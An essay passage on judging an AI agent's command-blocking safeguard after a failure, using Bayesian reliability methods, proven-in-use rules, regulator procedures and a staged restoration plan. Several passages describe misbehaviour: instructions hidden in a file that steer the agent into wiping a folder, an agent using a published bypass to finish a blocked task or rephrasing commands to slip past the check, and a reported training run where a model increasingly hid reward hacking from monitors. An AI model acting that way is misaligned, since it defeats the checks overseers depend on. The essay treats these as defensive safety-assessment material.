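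The check that failed on its 1,000th demand also qualifies for this tier. Confidence in its original claim has fallen to 26%, but one failure in 1,000 demands still supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 1 in 150. A check that failed on its 100th demand does not qualify, because its record supports only a pfd below about 1 in 15.

This weaker claim holds only if future commands resemble past ones and the reviewer catches the kinds of commands that the check misses.

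### The worst prior that the evidence allows

The uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. It starts with 99.9% of its weight on pfds above 1 in 1,000, but most of that weight lies on high values such as 1 in 3, which a few dozen clean demands rule out. Very little lies on values such as 1 in 800, which would make the claim false but could still allow the system to pass a long test. Nobody at the company has evidence for this distribution.

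Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids choosing a single prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 50% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. Of the infinitely many priors consistent with that statement, CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test results, and the assessor reports that confidence. The assessor has no evidence that excludes this worst prior, but does not have to believe in it.

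For the command check with a clean record, the worst prior puts half its weight on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and half just above 1 in 1,000, where a rate that violates the claim is most likely to produce a clean record. Each clean demand multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9999/0.999. The odds reach 99 to 1, or 99% confidence, after about 5,100 clean demands, not many more than the 4,602 needed under the uniform prior.

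Under the worst prior consistent with the assessor's statement, one failure reduces confidence in the claim to zero, and no number of later clean demands restores it. The statement did not exclude a perfect check, so this prior can put the whole favourable half of its weight on a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero. A perfect check cannot fail, so the failure rules out that half.

To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the pfd is small but not zero. Suppose experience with similar checks shows that none has a pfd below 1 in 100,000. The favourable half of the worst prior must then be at 1 in 100,000 or higher, and the claim can recover after about 9,300 demands in total with one failure. For the company's record of 6,000 demands, the lowest defensible confidence falls from 99.6% just before the failure to 79% just after it.

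So the same failure lowers confidence by 1.5 percentage points under the uniform prior and by about 20 under CBI. The difference comes entirely from what the assessor can justify assuming about the check before counting any demands.

### Recent results with observed failures

Early work on CBI mostly assumed a record with no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended CBI to records with rare failures. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extended it to failure-free evidence from a different operating environment.

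The most direct comparison with the older stopping rules is in Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). They took Littlewood and Wright's prediction rule and kept only the amounts of the uniform prior's weight that lie below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and a second boundary, and above the second boundary. They then looked for the worst prior that matches these three amounts, with the second boundary at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000.

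One failure raised the requirement from 9,229 demands to between 52,320 and 62,567, depending on the boundary. If the second boundary is higher than about 1 in 4,600, no number of failure-free demands is enough after a failure, because the worst prior can then put all the favourable weight on a probability of failure on demand that is too high for the forecast the rule requires.

For the command check, even the lowest of these figures means more than 46,000 further clean demands, or over twelve years of service. Most of the difference from the 9,300 in the worked example comes from the prior. In the worked example, the assessor already had good reason to be 50% confident that the pfd was at most 1 in 10,000, while the uniform prior puts only 0.01% of its weight in that range. Sound evidence about how the developer built the check can therefore reduce the number of clean demands needed by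 tens of thousands.

CBI may seem absurdly strict when it gives zero confidence in a check that has blocked thousands of commands, since such a check surely has some chance of blocking the next few. Salako and Muhammad reply that a confidence of zero shows only how little the assessor's evidence rules out. This is a good reason to use CBI to find gaps in a safety case, but a weaker reason to base every decision on the worst-case figure. A company that did so could almost never restore a permission after one failure, even for an excellent check.

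### When the record itself is in doubt

The calculations so far also rely on the safety case's assumption that demands on the safeguard are independent. This is reasonable for a reactor that rarely needs an emergency shutdown. But an AI agent may send the same kind of command many times in an afternoon, and a check that misses the first is likely to miss the rest.

Salako and Zhao show how much dependence between test results can matter. In the extreme case, every result in a test copies the first one. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so making the test longer adds no evidence. If an assessor gives even a small probability to such copying and none to the software being perfect, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free demands accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures starts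 to suggest that the test was too easy or that the testers missed the failures.

In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) add failures to the record. They find that a few failures followed by a long clean run can support more confidence than no failures at all, because a mixed record proves that the results do not simply copy each other. The clean run must be very long, however, and each additional failure considerably increases the length required, especially when failures are consecutive. If the assessor strongly suspected from the start that results come in clusters, even isolated failures can leave confidence permanently at zero.

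This fits the command check rather well. The company would have learned more about where the check was weak if the check had missed a few commands in testing, even though its perfect score looked like the best possible result.

The amount of detail in the log matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Like the command check, it can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre or by stopping a harmless one. They ask how many more correct decisions the monitor needs after its first failure before an assessor can again be 95% confident in its error rate.

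How much one failure should reduce confidence depends on whether the log records which kind of failure occurred. If a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails, it needs roughly 10 trillion more to recover the lost confidence when the log records the kind, but only about a thousandth as many when the log records just that a failure occurred. An assessor who has no evidence that a good monitor makes both kinds of error can never recover the lost confidence. Under the worst-case prior, a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds, so a single failure of that kind counts as proof that the monitor is bad.

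These numbers do not apply to the command check, because the study assumes an extremely strict target and adds both kinds of error together, while the check's pfd counts only dangerous commands that get through. But the study does show that a safeguard can look better when a company's logs leave out the kind of failure, even under a method designed to be cautious. For such logs, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of the two kinds and using the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, that means three calculations: one for two dangerous passes, one for two needless stops, and one for one of each.

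## Whether past operation still counts after a repair

The developer adds the missing rule, and version 4 of the command check now blocks synchronisation commands that would empty a folder. The company's records show that the check blocked 5,999 of 6,000 dangerous commands, but those records are all from version 3. The stopping rules add up the demands from before and after a failure as if they came from one system, and the company needs to know whether it can still combine them after a repair.

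### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers call an argument from past service a proven-in-use argument. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) cites the definition from Part 4 of IEC 61508 in a survey of safety arguments. Under that definition, the argument must use operational experience with a specific configuration of an element to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the element to reach its safety integrity level (SIL).

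Such an argument can replace proof that the developers followed the standard's methods against systematic failure, but the standard's other requirements still apply. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* lists them, including the limits on hardware architecture and the calculation of random hardware failures.

Under IEC 61508 and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, a record of past operation counts only for the component that produced it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes this to mean an identical software binary on an identical chip. The conditions of use must match too. IEC 61508 requires them to be the same as before or "sufficiently close", and if they differ at all, analysis and testing must show that hidden faults are still unlikely enough.

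The user also needs records of failures. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for a formal system that separates safe from dangerous failures, along with hours in use and a history of software revisions. Finally, the component must not have changed significantly. ISO 26262 accepts candidates that have served in other vehicle models or other industries, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), but the worked example from ISO (2012) includes an analysis of changes. ISO 26262 also requires less statistical confidence, 70% compared with 95% or 99% in IEC 61508, according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

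The assessor has to judge what counts as "sufficiently close". Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor. A hundred units have run version 1.4 of its software for up to a year, about half a million hours in total, without a dangerous failure. A new customer's plant then exposes the sensor to extreme heat for a few hours every day. The old plants got that hot only when something went wrong, and then they shut down, which restarted the software.

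In the new plant, the sensor's support chips, also a newer model, keep raising several errors at once. The error log overflows, and the software crashes about once every two weeks. SIL 1 allows roughly one such failure in ten years. The assessor had thought the two uses were similar enough because both stayed within the sensor's specification.

The IEC's 2016 technical specification on reused software is much stricter. It allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. Input combinations in the new use must have occurred in the old one "with the same relative frequency", and the hardware and demand profiles must be identical.

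### Testing the conditions on an AI agent

Ladkin and Littlewood derive their conditions from the usual formulas, which treat a service record like independent tosses of the same coin. For software, this requires an identical operational profile, a constant failure probability, no state carried over from one demand to the next, and perfect detection of failures.

Software with a maintenance mode illustrates why a new application's input profile must be identical to the old one. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. Service records rarely include this mode, because nobody considers it normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

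An agent's operational profile changes whenever someone rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool. If the company tells the operations agent to keep two folders tidy, synchronisation could go from a rare command to a daily one. The check's pfd would then be much higher, even though its program hadn't changed.

How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the target pfd. If at most 1 in 10,000 demands differ from those in the record, they can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the pfd. That is acceptable for a company claiming 1 in 1,000 with some margin, but not for one claiming 1 in 100,000. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, accept conditions that hold approximately, as long as they are plausible. That seems reasonable for the command check, provided the company can put an upper limit on the mismatch. Ladkin and Littlewood don't know how anyone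 could show an exact match for something as complex as an operating system.

A constant failure probability is realistic for hand-written rules between updates, but much less so for a check built on a language model that its supplier replaces every four months. At ten dangerous commands a day, each version would handle about 1,200 before being replaced, roughly a quarter as many as in the developer's original test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes carrying evidence over between versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible, because people can't explain the models well enough. Replacing the model behind the agent leaves the check unchanged, but the new agent may write different commands.

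Memory doesn't always disqualify a system. Ladkin and Littlewood accept a safety function that stores recent temperatures to work out how fast a vessel is heating, if an assessor can treat the whole series of readings as one input. By the same reasoning, a complete task could count as one demand on an agent that starts each task afresh. But an agent that keeps notes between tasks never returns to its starting state. For example, it may record on Monday that the check blocked a deletion but allowed a synchronisation, and then choose synchronisation on Tuesday.

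Detecting every failure is hard even for ordinary equipment. In Ladkin's story, the logger itself failed. Analog Devices adds that redundancy can hide failures, that people don't report minor ones, and that software glitches often disappear before anyone can reproduce them. The number of recorded failures is therefore best treated as a minimum.

An agent with a fixed model, fixed instructions and no lasting memory could come fairly close to meeting the conditions. But at ten dangerous commands a day, the company would have to run it without updates for well over a year to match the number of demands in the developer's test.

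### The dilemma of repair

If the developer keeps version 3, the record still describes the check in service, but the check will keep missing every synchronisation command that empties a folder. Littlewood and Wright note that in safety-critical work, people commonly demand the removal of all known faults. If the developer repairs the check, that fault should be gone, but the company will then be running version 4, which has no record.

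Taking away the agent's synchronisation tools seems to avoid the choice, because Version 3 stays in service and has blocked all 5,999 of the other dangerous commands. The company can reasonably rely on this figure for the narrower use if the remaining commands keep their old proportions and the failure stays on file. But it must not do this routinely, because if it dropped each kind of command from the count as soon as the check missed one, the record would look perfect however often the check failed.

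### Starting from zero

On the strictest view, operation before a repair no longer counts. A service record is a sample of one system's behaviour, and a repaired system is a different system, so demands from before the repair don't belong in its record. Schäbe and Braband write that a component whose bugs have been fixed usually has to count as a different component.

Ladkin comes to the same conclusion about the sensor. Its supplier repairs the fault and releases version 1.5, but cannot count version 1.4's operating record towards the new version because 1.4 was "disproven in use". The supplier separates the faulty logger from the part that processes the readings, justifies both by analysis, and then has to collect another half a million hours of operation with version 1.5.

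A repair can change a system without making its past operation uninformative. If the developer adds one rule to a check and leaves 200 others untouched, the commands that those 200 rules blocked before the repair are still evidence about those rules. Starting the record from zero also discards the failure along with the successes, which can make the next test too easy.

It may also discourage repairs. Later in Ladkin's story, a customer needs the sensor for a SIL 2 function. The supplier has to refuse because version 1.5 doesn't have enough hours in service. The customer goes to a competitor that logs less, leaves its software unchanged and qualifies through its development methods. The competitor's product may be no safer, and its sparser logs make faults harder to find.

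### Keeping the whole record

Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules count every demand and every failure, including those before the repair, and do not assume that the repair improved the system. This is cautious only if the repair did not make the system worse, and their model leaves out the possibility that it did.

Bad repairs are common in ordinary software. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to released versions of four large operating systems and found that about 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For faults in the timing of parallel processes, the share was 39%.

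These figures count incorrect fixes, some of which may just leave part of the old fault in place, so they don't measure the chance that a repair makes things worse. They also come from conventional programs. Retraining a language model to block synchronisation commands could change its decisions on unrelated commands, and the developer has no short list of edited lines to review. Still, if even one repair in ten makes a safeguard worse, it is hard to justify treating versions 3 and 4 as the same check.

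### Keeping part of the record

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, make the credit depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. The assessor has to supply only two beliefs:

- With confidence 1 − *α*, the old version's pfd is at most *p*.
- With confidence *c*, the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's.

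Both beliefs are true together with a probability of at least *c* − *α*. In that case, the new version's pfd is at most *p*. In all other cases, nothing rules out a new version that fails every time. So before anyone has tested the new version, its average pfd can be as high as

1 − (*c* − *α*)(1 − *p*)

when *c* is greater than *α*, and as high as 1 otherwise.

Clean demands improve this bound, since a check that always fails cannot block a single command. Write *w* for *c* − *α*. After *n* clean demands, the theorem gives the worst-case average as the highest value of

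[(1 − *w*)*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + *wp*(1 − *p*)ⁿ] / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ + *w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

over all values of *q* above *p*. Here *q* is the pfd of the new version if one of the two beliefs is false. A very high *q* would make the clean record almost impossible and a *q* near *p* would do little damage, so the worst value lies somewhere in between.

In one of the paper's cases, the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The company is in a similar position, since its record gives 98.3% confidence in the claim about version 3. The worst-case average pfd for the new version starts at about 1 in 9. It falls to 1 in 195 after ten demands without a failure and to about 1 in 960 after 1,000.

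The table compares this with the other two approaches. The first and last rows use the uniform prior. The rows between them are more cautious because they use the worst prior that the assessor's beliefs allow. The 50% row applies the same formula at a lower confidence level.

| Treatment of version 3's record | Average pfd of version 4 before any demands | After 10 clean demands | After 1,000 clean demands |
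|---|---|---|---|
| Start from zero | 1 in 2 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,002 |
| Keep part, 50% sure that version 4 is no worse | 1 in 2 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 780 |
| Keep part, 90% sure | 1 in 9 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 960 |
| Keep part, 99% sure | 1 in 48 | 1 in 585 | 1 in 990 |
| Keep everything, including the failure | 1 in 3,001 | 1 in 3,006 | 1 in 3,501 |

The old record makes the most difference in the first few days. After 1,000 clean demands, or a hundred days, an assessor who kept part of the record is no better off than one who discarded it, and after that the first assessor is worse off. The first assessor's bound never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many commands version 4 blocks. This is because the assessor said only that version 3 was at least that good and that version 4 was no worse, so both could be exactly at that limit.

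Littlewood and colleagues can remove this floor if the assessor has some confidence that the old system was perfect. Version 3 has failed, so the assessor can't have that confidence here. The company could instead lower the floor by describing version 3's likely pfd in more detail, or it could stop relying on the old record once version 4 has a long enough record of its own.

An assessor who is certain that version 4 is no worse than version 3 will be too optimistic if they start from the estimate for version 3 and update it with version 4's results, even though this seems cautious. In one case in the paper, this method gives an average pfd of about 1 in 12,000 after 10,000 clean demands, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief is about 1 in 7,200. Clean demands quickly rule out a terrible check, but if version 3 was terrible, version 4 could still be mediocre, which is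 harder to rule out.

The method's weak point is the number *c*. Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case where anyone has stated it. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. Yin and colleagues' figures would support roughly 75% to 85% for comparable software, even if every incorrect fix made the system worse. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) addresses the same problem for self-driving cars.

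The design of the repair can justify a higher value. Suppose the developer leaves version 3 untouched and adds a separate step that can only block commands. Version 4 then blocks everything that version 3 blocked, unless the new step interferes with the rest, for instance by crashing it. If version 4 is instead a retrained language model, it may allow commands that version 3 blocked, and without other evidence (see the next section) the company has little reason to go above 50%.

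So how much credit the company keeps for past operation should depend on the repair. It can keep most of the credit after a small addition to a set of fixed rules, but should keep very little after a change of model. In both cases, the failure should stay in the record, since it is also evidence about the developer who wrote the repair.

### When a bypass becomes public

A record of past operation can lose its value even if the system doesn't change. Suppose an engineer publishes an account of the missed synchronisation command before the company installs version 4. Someone who wants to damage the company could then hide instructions in a file the agent reads, telling it to synchronise a full folder with an empty one.

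If this produces one such command a day on top of the usual ten, version 3 will fail on 1 in 11 dangerous commands, even though its record the day before supported a pfd of about 1 in 1,000. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly point out that, with the maintenance mode, a malicious insider who knew the combination of inputs could keep the software out of action almost continually.

In ordinary use, demands on a safeguard trigger a fault only by chance. Once people look for the fault, past failure rates can't be used to predict future ones. Even without malice, another team may copy the published command because it is convenient, or the agent may find the account of the fault while searching for a way to finish a blocked task.

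Littlewood and colleagues point out that the theorem about repaired versions also applies to one system in two environments, with *c* now standing for confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old. They mention the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband describe how Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much more strongly than Ariane 4, which caused both the main and the backup unit to fail on its first flight in 1996.

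After someone publishes a working bypass, *c* is close to zero. Once *c* falls below *α*, the worst-case pfd is 1, and the old record provides no support. That is too pessimistic for the agent's harmless mistakes, which will go on much as before. The company should therefore make separate claims about accidental and deliberate demands, and use the old record only for the accidental ones. Repairing the check doesn't fully restore the old situation, because people who have read about one bypass may try variations on it.

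### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had an unusually large operating record when its cars' behavior around school buses began to attract attention. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus.

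Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July. NHTSA cited this mileage as one reason to think that similar incidents had probably happened before, rather than treating it as reassurance.

The demands on this safety function are encounters with stopped school buses. Most miles contain none, so a mile is the wrong unit. Hardly any occur in the summer holidays, so even a July without a violation would be almost no evidence of how the cars will perform in September. To estimate the pfd, an assessor would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally.

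Waymo had updated the affected cars by 17 November, and in December it filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It wrote in a letter of 20 November that five of them had happened that month, after Waymo said it had changed the software. The district later reported more, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

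If Waymo had reset its record after the update, it would have erased the earlier failures just before more of the same kind appeared. Keeping them would have given a better forecast. The later failures don't show that the update made the cars worse, since an incomplete repair could also produce them. To tell which happened, investigators need to know which software version each car was running. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that store the software version and driving conditions with every decision, which would let an assessor count each version's encounters separately.

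Waymo says that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and an update that affects only behaviour around school buses gives little reason to discard that evidence. But only encounters with stopped school buses after the update can show that the cars now stop for them.

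## What evidence restores confidence

A week after the failure, the company has closed the incident by recovering the deleted backup and removing the agent's destructive commands, and the developer has repaired the fault by releasing version 4. Neither step restores the claim about the check. That requires evidence that version 4 fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands of all kinds, and so far the company has learned about only one kind.

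Version 3 may have had faults besides the repaired one, which came up once in 1,398 dangerous commands in service. If it had no others, version 4 is nearly perfect. If it had three equally common faults, version 4 still has two of them and fails on about 1 in 700 dangerous commands, which is too often. The service record is weak evidence for choosing between these possibilities, because a check with one such fault has a 37% chance of failing exactly once in 1,398 dangerous commands, and a check with three has a 15% chance.

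### How the US nuclear regulator restores a grade

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for deciding when a nuclear power plant has recovered from a safety problem. Under its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the NRC gives a colour to each inspection finding and each performance indicator, a statistic that the plant reports every quarter. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. The NRC uses the colours of the open problems to place the plant in one of five columns, which determine how closely it watches the plant.

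| Column | What puts a plant there | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other White problems | Adds an inspection of the operator's analysis and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow problem | Adds a broader inspection |
| 4 | Several Yellow problems or one Red | Adds the broadest inspection and holds the operator to written commitments |
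| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Orders a shutdown |

For a White problem, inspectors follow NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026). They must establish that the operator understands the causes and extent of the problem, and that its repairs, both completed and planned, are prompt and effective. They don't have to repeat the operator's analysis, but they must challenge it rather than just confirm that a report exists. If the operator falls short on any of these objectives, the problem stays open and the inspectors normally continue or come back. Inspecting one White problem takes an estimated 16 to 40 hours.

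Finding out how far a problem extends takes two searches. NRC (2022) defines the extent of condition as the extent to which the actual condition exists elsewhere in the plant, and the extent of cause as the potential for the root cause to exist elsewhere. If a valve fails because of a bad maintenance method, the first search is for other failed valves, and the second is for anything else that staff maintained the same way.

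The inspections get more demanding as the column number rises. In Column 3, under NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), inspectors independently assess how far the problem and its causes extend. In Column 4, the NRC first promptly decides whether the plant may keep running.

A White finding stops counting against a nuclear plant on the day of the inspectors' closing meeting if they are satisfied, although the change becomes official only when the NRC issues its report and letter. How long the finding has been open doesn't matter. Until 2023, a finding had to count for four quarters, but the NRC dropped that rule, so an operator that fixes a problem quickly and thoroughly can now return to normal sooner.

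One good quarter doesn't restore a plant's rating either. If an indicator turns White in the second quarter and returns to Green in the third, the regulator opens a substitute White finding, which keeps the plant in Column 2 until it passes the inspection. An indicator can return to Green only because an old event has dropped out of the period it covers, even though the cause remains.

The operator of a plant in Column 4 must also meet its written commitments. The regulator expects real improvement at that level to take longer than several quarters, and it may continue extra oversight for two years after the plant leaves the column.

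The company should be stricter than this procedure and insist on finished repairs and a measured failure rate. The NRC can close a White problem while some repairs are only planned, as long as each has a date and inspectors will return to check it. The indicator may even still be White. A return to Column 1 therefore means that the regulator accepts the operator's diagnosis and plan, but not necessarily that anyone has measured how often the equipment now fails. That is tolerable at a plant where routine inspections continue, but an agent that acts alone may have far less supervision.

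Inspectors also make mistakes. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) examined a formal internal dissent about an inspection that followed an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington State. The inspection report mentioned inadequate procedures for cleaning the spent fuel pool, inaccurate survey records and no formal management of the pool's filters. Yet the inspectors accepted the operator's review of the problem's extent, and the panel "could not understand the rationale" for doing so. NRC training slides call for documentation that would convince an independent reader that the regulator had fully addressed the operator's actions. The file a company compiles to justify restoring an AI agent should meet the same standard, because the people who most want the agent back in service often write it.

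### Establishing the cause and its extent

The company's engineers have so far blamed the failure on a missing rule for synchronisation. This would not pass as a root cause under the NRC criteria, which require that the problem could not have occurred without the cause, that the operator can realistically correct the cause, and that correcting it prevents both the same problem and similar ones. Adding a synchronisation rule would prevent only the same problem. The procedure also lists "only a renaming of the effect" as a common error, and "the check missed synchronisation because it had no rule for synchronisation" comes close to that.

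Suppose the engineers find that the developer wrote the rules from a list of commands whose names suggest deletion. The check therefore ignores commands that destroy data as a side effect. The engineers can test this explanation by using it to predict new failures. If it is right, version 3 should also miss a command that restores an old copy of a database over the live one, and a command that moves one file on top of another. If version 3 blocks both, the engineers have found the wrong cause or only part of it.

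Suppose versions 3 and 4 each miss both commands. The developer adds rules for those commands and releases version 5. Without the search for the root cause, the company would have put version 4 into service and discovered the problem only when the next side effect occurred.

The engineers must also look for the same fault outside the check, because other teams may still run version 3 and the developer may have used the same list of names for a different product. If the search finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how much the search covered. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access, for example, missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident.

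Firmly establishing the cause of a failure justifies confidence about related failures, but not about unrelated faults, such as an error in the rule for shutting down servers. A company that knows the cause may also be tempted by an easy remedy. The NRC procedure warns that people sometimes overuse new procedures and training, and suggests considering changes to the design. For an AI agent, the easy remedy is a new line in its instructions, such as "never empty a backup folder". This may help, but the agent can still empty the folder.

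### Testing the repaired check

The quickest test is to resend the command that the safeguard failed to block. Engineers should run it on both version 3 and version 5, in the same conditions. If version 3 now blocks the command too, the test has not reproduced the failure, so a pass by version 5 doesn't show that the safeguard is fixed.

Even a proper before-and-after test covers very little, because a developer could pass it by blocking the exact text of the one command the safeguard missed. The engineers should also test versions with different folder names, tools and option orders. If the check is a language model, they should repeat each command, since the result can change from one try to the next. If the check blocks a command in all of 50 tries, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries without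 a miss, which a computer can run overnight.

The engineers should also rerun the 4,602 commands from the developer's test and the 1,397 that version 3 blocked in service, to check whether the repair broke anything that used to work. They can't use the results to estimate a new failure rate, because the developer has seen all these commands and may have adjusted the check to fit them.

Estimating the safeguard's new failure rate requires testing it on dangerous commands that the developer has not seen, with each type in the same proportion as in service. Only this evidence bears directly on the claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it is slow to collect and weak on rare types of command. If one type makes up 1 in 5,000 dangerous commands, a sample of 4,602 has about a 40% chance of containing none of that type.

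Outside assessors can search for such rare commands. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three jobs for these assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness assessments, they choose their own methods, including attempts to get around the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

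The Frontier Model Forum reports that rerunning a developer's tests often exposes scoring errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. But rerunning the original test of the command check would have produced the same perfect score, because none of the test's 4,602 commands deleted data by synchronising folders. An assessor free to try anything might well have thought to test that method.

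Suppose such an assessor spends two weeks attacking version 5 and finds nothing. To judge how reassuring this is, the company can disable ten rules in a copy of the check, without saying which, and ask the assessor to find the gaps. The clean result on version 5 is fairly reassuring if the assessor finds nine of them, but nearly worthless if the assessor finds only two. The search doesn't give a failure rate, because the assessor deliberately picks commands that the agent would rarely send.

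### A second safeguard and a limited trial

The company can also restore the agent's permission without fully restoring the claim about the check. Suppose it sets its storage to keep deleted and overwritten files for 30 days, where the agent's account cannot reach them. If this saves the data nine times out of ten, and its failures are independent of the check's, the check needs a pfd of only 1 in 100, just as it would with a reviewer who catches nine misses in ten. Showing that at 99% confidence takes about 460 demands without a failure, or 46 days.

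The evidence for the check has not improved, so its recorded figure should be 1 in 100 until the check has faced more demands. The company also has to test the storage, which may have its own faults and is a weak safeguard if one administrator can change its setting by mistake. The storage doesn't protect against commands that destroy no files, such as shutting down a server while a customer is using it.

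A limited trial at a lower permission tier shows what a laboratory test easily misses, because it uses real tasks, real servers and the staff who will have to respond when something goes wrong. Under "acts with approval", a person also has a chance to catch what the check lets through.

A trial small enough for careful approval places few demands on the check. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each destructive command, one person can read about 240 a day. That is roughly a twentieth of the agent's usual 5,000, so about one dangerous command arrives every two days, or about 30 in nine weeks. Such a trial can show that the check is correctly installed and that people know their jobs, but it adds almost nothing to the statistical evidence. It also doesn't show how the agent behaves when nobody reviews its commands.

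### When fewer failures mean worse detection

All this evidence depends on people noticing failures. The recorded number of failures is the true number multiplied by the share that people detect. If the company used to notice nine in ten wrong passes and now notices three in ten, its recorded failures drop by two thirds even though the check is no better.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, describes an effect of this kind that Google found in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

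Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the terms would have wrongly thought that the problem was going away. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

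By these figures, a monitor that detects only the shortcuts a model mentions could have caught at most 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and their number rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions did, the most the monitor could find would fall by about 10%, from 888 to 801, even though there were more shortcuts to find.

The company could easily repeat this mistake. If it penalises the agent in training whenever the command check blocks something, the agent may learn to avoid dangerous commands, or it may learn to write them in forms the check doesn't recognise. In both cases, the check blocks fewer commands and the company counts fewer dangerous ones.

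The company should therefore test its detection separately before it accepts that failures have fallen. Each month, engineers could bypass the check, delete twenty dummy files, and count how many of the deletions staff notice. If staff noticed eighteen before the repair and seventeen after it, a fall in real failures is believable, but not if they now notice only five, because they could be missing more of the real failures too.

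OpenAI had to improve its detection after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in October that the system in use on 21 July had gaps.

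The monitors now run where they were missing in July, but how much misbehaviour they catch needs separate evidence, and METR's finding concerns the earlier system. OpenAI may well record more misbehaviour at first than before. That would be a reason to think that the new coverage works, not that the models had become worse.

### A restoration plan for the command check

At ten dangerous commands a day, completing the old record with 635 more failure-free demands would take about nine weeks. A new test of 4,602 demands would take about fifteen months. Few companies would wait that long, and the developer would probably release another version in the meantime. The company therefore plans to collect 635 real demands and simulate the other 3,967.

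| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | No destructive commands | A confirmed cause; a finished search for similar faults; version 5 blocks the failed command, its variants and everything that version 3 blocked |
| Next nine weeks | Acts with approval on a twentieth of the servers; advises only on the rest | 635 clean real demands; 3,967 clean simulated demands; a search by outside assessors; a working 30-day store for deleted files |
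| Four more weeks | Acts alone on a tenth of the servers | Staff notice the dummy failures; the number and mix of dangerous commands match the safety case |
| Afterwards | Acts alone on all servers | |

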